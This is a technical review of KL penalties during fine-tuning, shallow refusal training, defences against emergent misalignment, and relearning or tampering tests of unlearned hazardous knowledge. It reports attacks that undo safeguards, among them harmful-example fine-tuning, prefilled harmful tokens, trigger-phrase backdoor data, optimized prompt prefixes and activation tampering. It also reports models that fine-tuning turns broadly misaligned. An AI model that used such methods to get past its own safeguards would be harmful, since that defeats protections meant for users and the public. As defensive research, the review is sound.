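### Two directions of KL divergence

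KL divergence isn't symmetric, so there are two possible penalties. With p for the trained model and p_ref for the reference model, they are:

KL(p‖p_ref) = Σ p(y) · log[p(y) / p_ref(y)]

KL(p_ref‖p) = Σ p_ref(y) · log[p_ref(y) / p(y)]

KL(p‖p_ref) is large when the trained model often produces something the reference almost never produces, while KL(p_ref‖p) is large when the trained model almost never produces something the reference often produces. Suppose a reference model answers a harmful request with one of two refusals, each with probability 0.49, and complies with probability 0.02.

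| Model | First refusal | Second refusal | Harmful answer | KL(p‖p_ref) | KL(p_ref‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Has lost one refusal | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Often complies | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.27 | 0.60 |

KL(p‖p_ref) is therefore the better guard against new harmful behaviour, and KL(p_ref‖p) is better at preserving the variety of the model's existing behaviour. Researchers often call one direction "reverse" KL, but they don't agree on which. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) uses the name for KL(p‖p_ref), while *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses it for KL(p_ref‖p).

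### Which direction training data can imitate

Mixing the reference model's own answers into a training file approximates a KL(p_ref‖p) penalty, because the average cross-entropy on those answers has the same gradient as that penalty.

For example, suppose the trained model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the reference gives each 0.5. The cross-entropy gradient at A's logit is −0.2 if the token sampled from the reference is A and 0.8 if it is B. Both are equally likely, so the average is 0.3, the exact gradient of KL(p_ref‖p) at that logit.

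In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra safety training. To limit drift, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with the original model's own answers. Each batch contained 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones. The model's win rate against an older model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

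The gradient of KL(p‖p_ref) is harder to obtain:

∇KL(p‖p_ref) = Σ p(y) · log[p(y) / p_ref(y)] · ∇log p(y)

The samples must now come from the model being trained, which changes at every step, so they can't be prepared in advance. The trainer also has to multiply each sample's gradient by its log-ratio, log[p(y)/p_ref(y)].

Reinforcement fine-tuning already samples from the current model, so subtracting a multiple of the log-ratio from each answer's score would give the correct KL penalty. However, the customer's grader receives only the answer's text, not the two log-probabilities it would need.

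### A penalty with no effect

This penalty is possible on a service that returns log-probabilities, but it is easy to implement incorrectly. In the example, the log-ratio is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 for token A and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 for token B. If the trainer samples tokens from the trained model, the log-ratio averages 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193, the correct KL divergence. A developer might naturally put the sampled log-ratio into the loss and let the software compute the gradient.

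That gradient is zero on average. The reference probabilities are constants, so only log p(y) contributes. Its derivative with respect to A's logit is 0.2 for token A and −0.8 for token B, and 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The true gradient multiplies each derivative by its log-ratio:

0.8 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.916) × (−0.8) = 0.222

The software treats the sampled tokens as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes how often the model produces each token.

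Another common estimate, often called K3, is p_ref/p − 1 − log(p_ref/p). It has the same average as the log-ratio but usually varies less from sample to sample. The trainer can differentiate either estimate as part of the loss or subtract it from the reward. The table gives the resulting gradients at A's logit and how each choice performed when Shah and colleagues used it to train language models.

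| Penalty | Gradient if A is sampled | Gradient if B is sampled | Average gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio in the loss | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 | Unstable |
| Log-ratio in the reward | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 | Stable |
| Half the squared log-ratio in the loss | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 | Not tested |
| K3 in the loss | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.019 | −0.467 | −0.078 | Collapsed |

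Using K3 in the loss gives a gradient of 0.300, which is that of KL(p_ref‖p), not of the intended KL(p‖p_ref). Using K3 in the reward is worse because its average gradient here is negative, so training would raise A's probability further above the reference. This may help explain the collapse.

Fireworks AI publishes sample code that contains the mistake described in the table's first row. The code implements GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The user's function sums log p − log p_ref over the answer's tokens, multiplies the sum by 0.001 and adds the result to the loss.

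The reference log-probabilities have no effect on the gradient in this code, so using a different reference model would not change training. The term has the same effect as subtracting 0.001 from every answer's relative score. If the answers are fresh samples from the current model, this makes no difference on average. The term is probably harmless at such a small weight, but it doesn't limit drift.

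The correction needs no further data from the service. Replacing the summed log-ratio with half its square gives a gradient that is correct on average for the KL divergence over whole answers, again provided the samples are fresh. Squaring each token's log-ratio separately would give only part of that gradient, because each token also affects how far later tokens drift.

Tang and Munos warn that such errors may affect several open-source projects, including TRL, a widely used training library. They tested the effects with Llama models on mathematics problems. When an 8-billion-parameter model stayed close to its reference, using K3 in the loss worked about as well as using the correct gradient. The two directions of KL are nearly equal when the models are similar.

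The choice of gradient mattered more when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced KL(p‖p_ref), while K3 reduced it only slightly. A gradient that also accounted for each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With the log-ratio in the loss, training was unstable for Qwen at 0.1 and 1, and for Llama at every weight except 0.1. That term averages to zero but still adds noise, and more noise at larger weights. The correct version, with the log-ratio in the reward, gave better results in mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

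*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise in KL estimates by using the KL divergence over the whole next-token distribution at each position, instead of only the sampled token's log-ratio.

### Protecting the first few tokens

A penalty can vary in strength over the course of an answer. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. They tested models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. When they started the safety-trained model's answers with five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1 percent of the time.

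Fine-tuning can quickly undo such shallow safety training. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the safety-trained model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six steps, and changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most. Ten steps on Samsum, a harmless dataset of conversation summaries, raised the rate to 22.1 percent. Qi and colleagues suggest this happens because the model has learned to begin with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help", while the new examples start directly with the answer. The first tokens therefore produce large gradients, which may also disrupt the model's refusals.

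Their remedy compares each token's log-probability with the reference model's:

rₜ = log p(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎) − log p_ref(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎)

L = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ(βₜ·rₜ)

This is the NPO formula with the sign of r reversed, applied to each token separately. The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a weight of 2σ(−βₜ·rₜ), which starts at 1 and falls as training raises the token's probability. If that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the weight falls to 0.89 when βₜ is 0.1, but to 0.02 when βₜ is 2.

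Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, including a version with β set to 2 for every token.

| Fine-tuning data | Measure (%) | Before | Standard loss | First tokens protected | β = 2 for all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Harmful answers | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Harmful examples with a trigger phrase, plus refusals without it | Harmful answers when the phrase appears | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 | 1.4 |
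| Samsum | Harmful answers | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Samsum | Word overlap with reference summaries | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 42.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Correct answers | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 2.1 |

Protecting only the first tokens preserved most of the safety training and only slightly reduced performance on summaries. It lowered Llama's mathematics score by 4.3 points but did not lower that of Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, which scored 63.6 percent compared with 63.3 percent under the standard loss. Setting β to 2 for every token was safer but left Llama far worse at mathematics than before training. Setting β to 0.1 for every token gave almost no protection against the harmful examples, and 86.2 percent of answers were harmful.

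Part of the protection came from the learning rate, which Qi and colleagues raised gradually over the first ten steps. At the first step every weight is 1, so the new loss acts like ordinary cross-entropy, and a large step can do damage before the protection takes effect. After training on the harmful examples, the protected model gave harmful answers 4.6 percent of the time with the gradual start and 29.1 percent without it.

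On Samsum, the gradual start alone reduced harmful answers from 23.4 to 3.8 percent, close to the 3.2 percent achieved with both measures. A provider could therefore prevent much of the accidental damage without changing the loss. But when the model was fine-tuned on the 100 harmful examples, the gradual start alone made no difference, and 89.4 percent of answers were harmful.

The loss needs only one log-probability per token from each model, so it would suit a service that accepts output-level losses. It defends against malicious customers only if the provider imposes it, because an attacker who could choose the loss would choose ordinary cross-entropy.

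Before a model is fine-tuned, safety training can also teach it to refuse partway through a harmful answer. The extra safety training mentioned earlier did this with examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, with the loss applied only to the refusal. This lowered the five-token attack's success rate from 42.1 to 2.8 percent. But after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the improved model still gave harmful answers 55.2 percent of the time.

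*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly its training method suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The method also made models more resistant to attacks that supply the beginning of an answer.

### Regularized training against emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and others found that fine-tuning a model to write code with hidden security flaws could also make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It is a problem for any company that sells fine-tuning, because a customer's data may look narrow or even harmless.

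Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested defences that a provider could build into its service in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, with 5,400 examples per training run. They then asked the models 24 versions of open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored low on alignment but was still coherent.

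They also measured harmful answers within the training domain, because they wanted a defence that lets the customer teach the model the narrow task. The narrow task in these experiments was itself harmful, which makes it a convenient test of whether a penalty can allow narrow learning while limiting broad change.

One defence adds a KL penalty, calculated over the whole next-token distribution at every position in the training examples. This requires no sampling, so it avoids the gradient problems described above. A second defence adds harmless prompts, paired with the original model's answers, to the training data, which approximates KL(p_ref‖p) on those prompts. A third, Interleaving++, also adds harmless examples, but it selects those to which a deliberately misaligned model assigns much lower probability than the original model does, and it excludes refusals.

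The table gives results for the 7B model. The first number in each cell is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, which should be low. The second is the percentage of misaligned answers to questions within the training domain, which should stay near its level without a defence.

| Training data | No defence | KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 5% original model's answers | 5% Interleaving++ |
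|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.8 / 54.1 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Law | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 2.5 / 23.4 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 4.5 / 54.0 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.6 / 17.3 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90 percent of the broad misalignment, but it also removed between a third and two-thirds of the narrow learning. This is unsurprising, because the penalty applied to the same answers that the task loss was teaching. Mixing in the original model's answers removed 77 to 94 percent of the broad misalignment without reducing the narrow learning. A customer could mix in these answers through an existing supervised fine-tuning service.

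The KL penalty did have advantages over mixing the original model's answers into the training data. With the penalty, 0.5 to 2.3 percent of the 7B model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 9 to 17 percent with the mixed data. On medicine, the penalty left 2.5 percent of the 32B model's general answers misaligned, compared with 11.4 percent when the original model's answers made up 5 percent of the mixed data. Raising that share to 20 percent reduced misalignment to 2.3 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

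A smaller λ sometimes offers a better compromise. With λ at 0.03, the 7B model trained on code gave misaligned general answers only 0.5 percent of the time and kept nearly all its narrow learning. With medical training data, the same λ left general misalignment at 10.3 percent. With λ at 0.3, general misalignment from the medical data was zero, but narrow misalignment fell from 51.7 to 6.6 percent.

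Penalizing changes in activations was less successful. LDIFS, a squared-distance penalty applied at every fifth layer, had almost no effect on broad misalignment. Its results were nearly the same for coefficients from 0.01 to 1, which suggests that even the largest was too weak to affect training.

Another defence adds a direction associated with evil behaviour to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. This reduces the pressure on the model to learn the behaviour. The method almost eliminated broad misalignment in the code-trained and medicine-trained 7B models, but it requires access to activations. A simpler version replaces the system prompt during training with "You are an evil, malicious assistant." It reduced broad misalignment substantially in the 32B model, but much less in the 7B model for three of the four datasets.

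### The cost in learning

A penalty strong enough to prevent unwanted changes can also prevent useful ones. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems in which the symbols had new meanings. In one version, plus and times swapped places, so 4 + 2 was 8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three altered versions from 0–1 percent to 30–38 percent. With a KL penalty of λ = 0.1, accuracy didn't improve.

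The direction of the penalty helps explain why. Suppose the reference model gives the correct next token a probability of one in a million. With λ at 0.1, the sum of cross-entropy and KL(p‖p_ref) is lowest when the trained model gives that token a probability of 0.69. If the answer contained five such tokens, the model would write all five correctly only about 15 percent of the time. For a token with a reference probability of one in a trillion, the sum is lowest at a probability of 0.37.

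KL(p_ref‖p) is less restrictive, with a best value of 0.91 in both cases. It penalizes the model for giving less probability to its old answers, and the penalty barely depends on how unlikely the new answer used to be. It is therefore a better choice when a task requires truly new behaviour, but a weaker barrier to harmful behaviour that the reference almost never showed.

The arithmetic test was designed to be difficult for a KL penalty, and other tasks gave milder results. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored zero before fine-tuning, 44.6 percent after fine-tuning with the penalty, and 41.6 percent after fine-tuning without it.

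The penalty's drawback was clearer in reinforcement learning on GSM8K. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO but no KL penalty raised accuracy from 66.3 to 90.7 percent, averaged over three runs.

| Defence during GRPO | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 90.7 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 87.7 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.3 | 78.3 |
| KL penalty, weight 1.0 | 61.3 |
| 5% harmless supervised data | 91.3 |
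| Evil direction added, strength 5 | 38.3 |

The KL penalty with a weight of 1 left the model worse than it was before training. The evil direction, which had worked in supervised fine-tuning, did even more damage here.

### Keeping misbehaviour narrow

Researchers can also use a KL penalty to train a model to misbehave in only one domain. In principle, the task loss trains the model to give, for example, bad medical advice, while the penalty keeps its answers on other subjects close to the reference model's. Comparing this model with a broadly misaligned one could show why misbehavior learned in narrow training so often spreads to other domains.

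Kaczér and colleagues describe work by Soligo, Turner and others that used KL regularization to keep narrow misbehaviour from becoming general. It found that a little further training without the penalty makes the misbehaviour general again. Soligo, Turner and others argue that this happens because general misalignment is easier to learn than the narrow kind, requires a smaller change to the weights and is more stable.

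Changing a fixed service's other training settings may not offer a way around this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No schedule taught the advice equally well with meaningfully less broad misalignment. In most of their experiments across models and datasets, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset, with ordinary cross-entropy throughout, so a different loss or training mixture might still work.

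Emergent misalignment may also be less robust than the early results suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, mostly because the answers differed in length. Once the lengths were similar, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Experiments that mix good answers into harmful training data should therefore keep the good and harmful answers similar in length, so that an effect of length isn't mistaken for an effect of content.

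The experiments with KL penalties used open-weight models of at most 32 billion parameters, while Betley and others found the clearest emergent misalignment in larger models such as GPT-4o, which is closed. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's training service, and lists the spread of behaviour from narrow fine-tuning as an open question, but the grants are for research on open-weight models.

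## Tests of whether unlearned knowledge is gone, 2024–2026

Li and colleagues' own test of RMU showed that further training can undo unlearning. After any unlearning method, a model that fails a test of hazardous knowledge may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it in its weights but fail to use it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference precisely. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948, which nobody could distinguish from 1949 by guessing. Imagine two versions of history, one with each year, and a model trained in each. If unlearning removes the fact, the resulting weights give no clue about which history a model came from. In symbols:

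I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the model's weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning method, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the weights still reveal the answer after unlearning but the model no longer gives it, the method has only suppressed the knowledge.

### The relearning test

Nobody can calculate this quantity for billions of weights, so researchers fine-tune the unlearned model briefly and test it again. If its score rises, the fine-tuning may have revived knowledge still in the weights or taught it again. Text that doesn't contain the answers can't teach them, so fine-tuning on unrelated or partly related text is more informative than fine-tuning on the forget set, even though an attacker would probably choose the forget set.

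Deeb and Roger used facts for which knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They divided each set of facts into five groups of 157 and applied unlearning to all five. They then fine-tuned the model on four groups, or 628 facts, and tested it on the fifth.

A control experiment checked that the groups were independent by assigning random birthdays to random names and running the same fine-tuning on a model that had never seen them. The model's accuracy on the fifth group was at most 31.2 percent, not much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. A much higher score in an unlearned model would therefore have to come from knowledge it already had.

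### What a little fine-tuning brought back

Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. The facts the model had learned in pretraining came from historical dates, MMLU and WMDP. They considered unlearned models that had lost at most 5 percent of their accuracy on other questions. After fine-tuning, these models reached at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy.

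That ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing contributes to both scores. If the original model scores 70 percent, a ratio of 88 percent means the unlearned model scores about 62 percent, regaining about four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing. The knowledge is still far from removed. Weakening or dropping the retain term to allow stronger unlearning often didn't prevent the recovery either.

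The invented birthdays gave a different result when the model first learned them through fine-tuning. The ratio was below 35 percent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but remained high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, making them easier to remove. TOFU's invented authors also enter the model through fine-tuning, so a method that succeeds on TOFU may be less effective at removing knowledge learned in pretraining, though this evidence comes from only one dataset.

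They also checked that the test can detect knowledge known to be there. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, although the facts must have stayed in the first half. Fine-tuning on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83 percent.

A failure to recover knowledge is weaker evidence, because another method might still recover it. The test also doesn't suit skills such as coding, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

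*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* used far less training. The researchers compared versions of Zephyr-7B treated with RMU, NPO and DPO. The DPO version learned to refuse questions on the hazardous topics, so it served as the ordinary safety training baseline for unlearning.

| WMDP biology score of Zephyr-7B (%) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
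| After treatment | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After fine-tuning on 10 texts from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| After fine-tuning on 5 texts from the forget set | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| With activations altered but weights unchanged | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| With an optimized prompt prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

Fine-tuning on ten short texts undid almost all of RMU's effect. The paper calls these texts unrelated, which is slightly imprecise because they come from a collection of harmless biology. But they exclude the hazardous material, and ten short texts could hardly teach a model enough to double its score. With 1,000 such texts, all three models fully recovered.

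The last two rows are even stronger evidence because they involve no training. The prompt prefix came from a version of GCG adapted to unlearned models. Standard GCG had failed against RMU because of a weakness in the attack. But some prefixes raised the multiple-choice score without restoring the model's ability to hold a conversation, so a recovered score doesn't always mean the model is usable.

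NPO held up best, and the researchers saw signs that it removes knowledge more deeply than RMU. But it lowered the MMLU score from 58.1 to 52.1 percent, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1 percent.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of unlearning methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models with 11 attacks, five of which changed only the prompt and six of which tampered with weights or activations. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. The table shows five of the methods, including erasure of language memory (ELM) and TAR, which trains a model to withstand later fine-tuning.

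| Method | WMDP biology after unlearning (%) | After the best prompt attack (%) | After the best tampering attack (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

RR best balanced low hazardous knowledge with preserved ability, and prompts hardly affected it, but tampering restored most of the original score. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 texts raised the score by more than 25 points. Some attacks used papers from the forget set, so new learning may explain part of the largest increases, but it is unlikely to explain the increases after a single step.

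### TamperBench and refusals

Refusal training has the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences such as RR and TAR. It measured harmful answers with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complies with a harmful request. A model that refuses may still know the answer, so the results concern how durable safety training is, not whether knowledge has been removed.

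Researchers ran nine attacks and tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. An attack counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than 10 percent. Without this limit, some models became more compliant but much less capable. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 percent under full fine-tuning.

Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. Smaller experiments on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave scores of 0.88 and 0.93, so high scores aren't limited to small models. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to comply.

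The search over settings matters because a defence can look strong against one learning rate and fail at another. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found a large gap between developers' claims and the results of independent tests. Papers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best result in independent tests was several hundred.

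### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built the threat of fine-tuning into the loss. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as a form of unlearning. It then minimizes:

L = λ_TR · average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

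Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned the model. For hazardous knowledge, L_TR is the negative entropy of the model's next-token probabilities on hazardous text. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the sky example, the original probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 have an entropy of 0.83, while three equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10. TAR therefore trains the model to keep this entropy high on hazardous text even after an attacker has fine-tuned it.

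The retain term combines cross-entropy on harmless text with the squared distance from the starting model's activations.

Tamirisa and colleagues also tried maximizing the attacker's cross-entropy instead of its entropy. The model learned to raise that loss sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon brought it back down. When they maximized entropy, the model eventually resisted the simulated attack at every step.

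Differentiating through a whole attack would take a lot of compute, so TAR approximates the gradient. Suppose a simulated attack moves one weight from 2 to 5. TAR calculates the gradient at 5 but uses it to update the original weight of 2. This treats the attack as a fixed shift, even though changing the starting weight would also change the attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on the resulting models, usually for 500 steps. The table gives the average score after these attacks. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, excluding subjects related to the hazard.

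| WMDP subject | Untreated model (%) | RMU, before → after attacks (%) | TAR, before → after attacks (%) | General knowledge, untreated → TAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR was far more robust than RMU, but it reduced general knowledge by 10.6 points on average. Its resistance varied when attackers used unfamiliar learning rates or methods that train only a few weights, such as LoRA. An average over 26 attacks can obscure these failures, which matter because an attacker needs only one method that works.

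Later tests found that TAR did more damage than the MMLU scores suggest. In Che and colleagues' comparison, the TAR model still scored 54 percent on MMLU but only 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, because it struggled to write fluently. Hossain and colleagues found that the released refusal version lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12 but scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for about 8 points of that difference.

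A custom fine-tuning loss can implement TAR, but only on a service that lets the user copy and restore the weights around each simulated attack. The service must also provide full next-token distributions to compute the entropy, and activations to compute the retain term. Tamirisa and colleagues used 64-step attacks and 750 updates. Running a new attack for every update would add 48,000 training steps, although they found a way to sample attacks that takes less compute.

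Other methods aim for similar protection with less compute. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), small changes to a model's weights can reverse unlearning done with NPO. Sharpness-aware minimization trains the model to withstand the small weight change that would do the most harm. Combined with NPO, it reportedly matches TAR's robustness with much less compute. A service could support this combination with losses on output probabilities if it also let the user shift the weights temporarily.

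*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds BECON to NPO. After relearning with 60 examples from the forget set, Zephyr-7B scored 63 percent on WMDP biology with NPO alone and 36 percent with BECON added. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses a test like Deeb and Roger's and also reports a much lower WMDP cybersecurity score after the attack.

These results are encouraging, but *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that relearning still worked against several well-known unlearning methods, including some said to resist it. Some methods slowed relearning at low learning rates, but none prevented it once the researchers searched a wide enough range of rates. BECON's result with 60 examples would be more convincing if it held up under a similar search.

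### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether making a model behave as if it had perfectly unlearned something is enough to remove the knowledge. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a comparison model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model with a KL loss to match the comparison model's outputs on text in both languages. The match, which is what output-level unlearning ideally achieves, was almost exact.

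The researchers then fine-tuned both models on Korean for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the model that had never seen it. Similarly, a model that had previously learned multiplication and division relearned them much faster than one that had never learned them.

Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialized model to match the same outputs from another model, a method called distillation. It learned Korean about as slowly as the comparison model. The loss was the same and only the starting weights differed, so a loss on outputs can reach its minimum while the old ability remains in the weights. This is a problem for NPO and every other loss that uses only token probabilities.

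In practice, there is no ideal comparison model to copy, so Lee and colleagues applied gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model's predictions maximally uncertain, then distilled the unlearned model into a fresh one. The fresh model was much harder to retrain than the unlearned one, and sometimes almost as hard as a model trained on filtered data. The result still depended on the quality of the initial unlearning. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left only 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction, and distillation helped it less than it helped the other methods.

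Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

w_new = (1 − α)·w + α·β·noise

UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs) shrinks an unlearned model's weights and adds noise to them, then repairs the damaged model through distillation. With α at 0.6, β at 0.1 and a noise value of 0.2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.212. A larger α destroys more of the old weights, which makes relearning harder but means that repair requires more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, used 60 to 80 percent as much computing power, and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

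Even 60 percent of the original training would be very expensive for a frontier model. The method is more attractive to a developer who already plans to distill a large model into a smaller one, because unlearning the large model first would add little to the cost. The experiments with full comparison models used very small networks, although Lee and colleagues also report better robustness on WMDP.

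The KL loss in this method is simple, but a fine-tuning service would also have to let the customer randomize the weights and then train on something closer to a pretraining dataset. LoRA isn't suitable because it adds a small correction to the old weights and can't replace them.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Never training a model on certain knowledge may be the surest way to keep that knowledge out of its weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about hazardous biology.

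The filter had two stages. The first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, and these made up 8.42 percent of the main dataset. In the second, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and returned the ones it judged harmless to the training data. The strictest version skipped this review and removed every flagged document.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models treated with the best methods applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the training compute and took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs.

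That cost is low only for a developer about to train a new model, since an existing model would have to be pretrained again. No fine-tuning loss can achieve the same result, because fine-tuning starts after the model has been trained on the text.

The experiment also used fairly weak models. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50 percent on WMDP biology, well below Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 70 percent. The experiment can't rule out that a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless science.

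Even after filtering, a model can still use a fact it never learned if the fact appears in the prompt, for example in web search results. Circuit breakers helped with this problem, so they can complement filtering even though fine-tuning easily removes them. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with hazardous text in the prompt.

### Closed services and open weights

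Suppression may be enough for a closed model whose users can send only prompts. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best prompt attack raised RR's score by just two points. But those attacks used single requests, and Bullwinkel and colleagues showed that longer conversations can get harmful answers from a model with circuit breakers.

Relearning tests are still useful for such a model because a developer can't try every prompt. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of Che and colleagues' prompt attacks in 64 of 65 models, and at least as much as separate attacks from the UK AI Security Institute in 60 of 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might recover, but the estimate can be much too high. For RR, tampering recovered 40 points and prompts only two.

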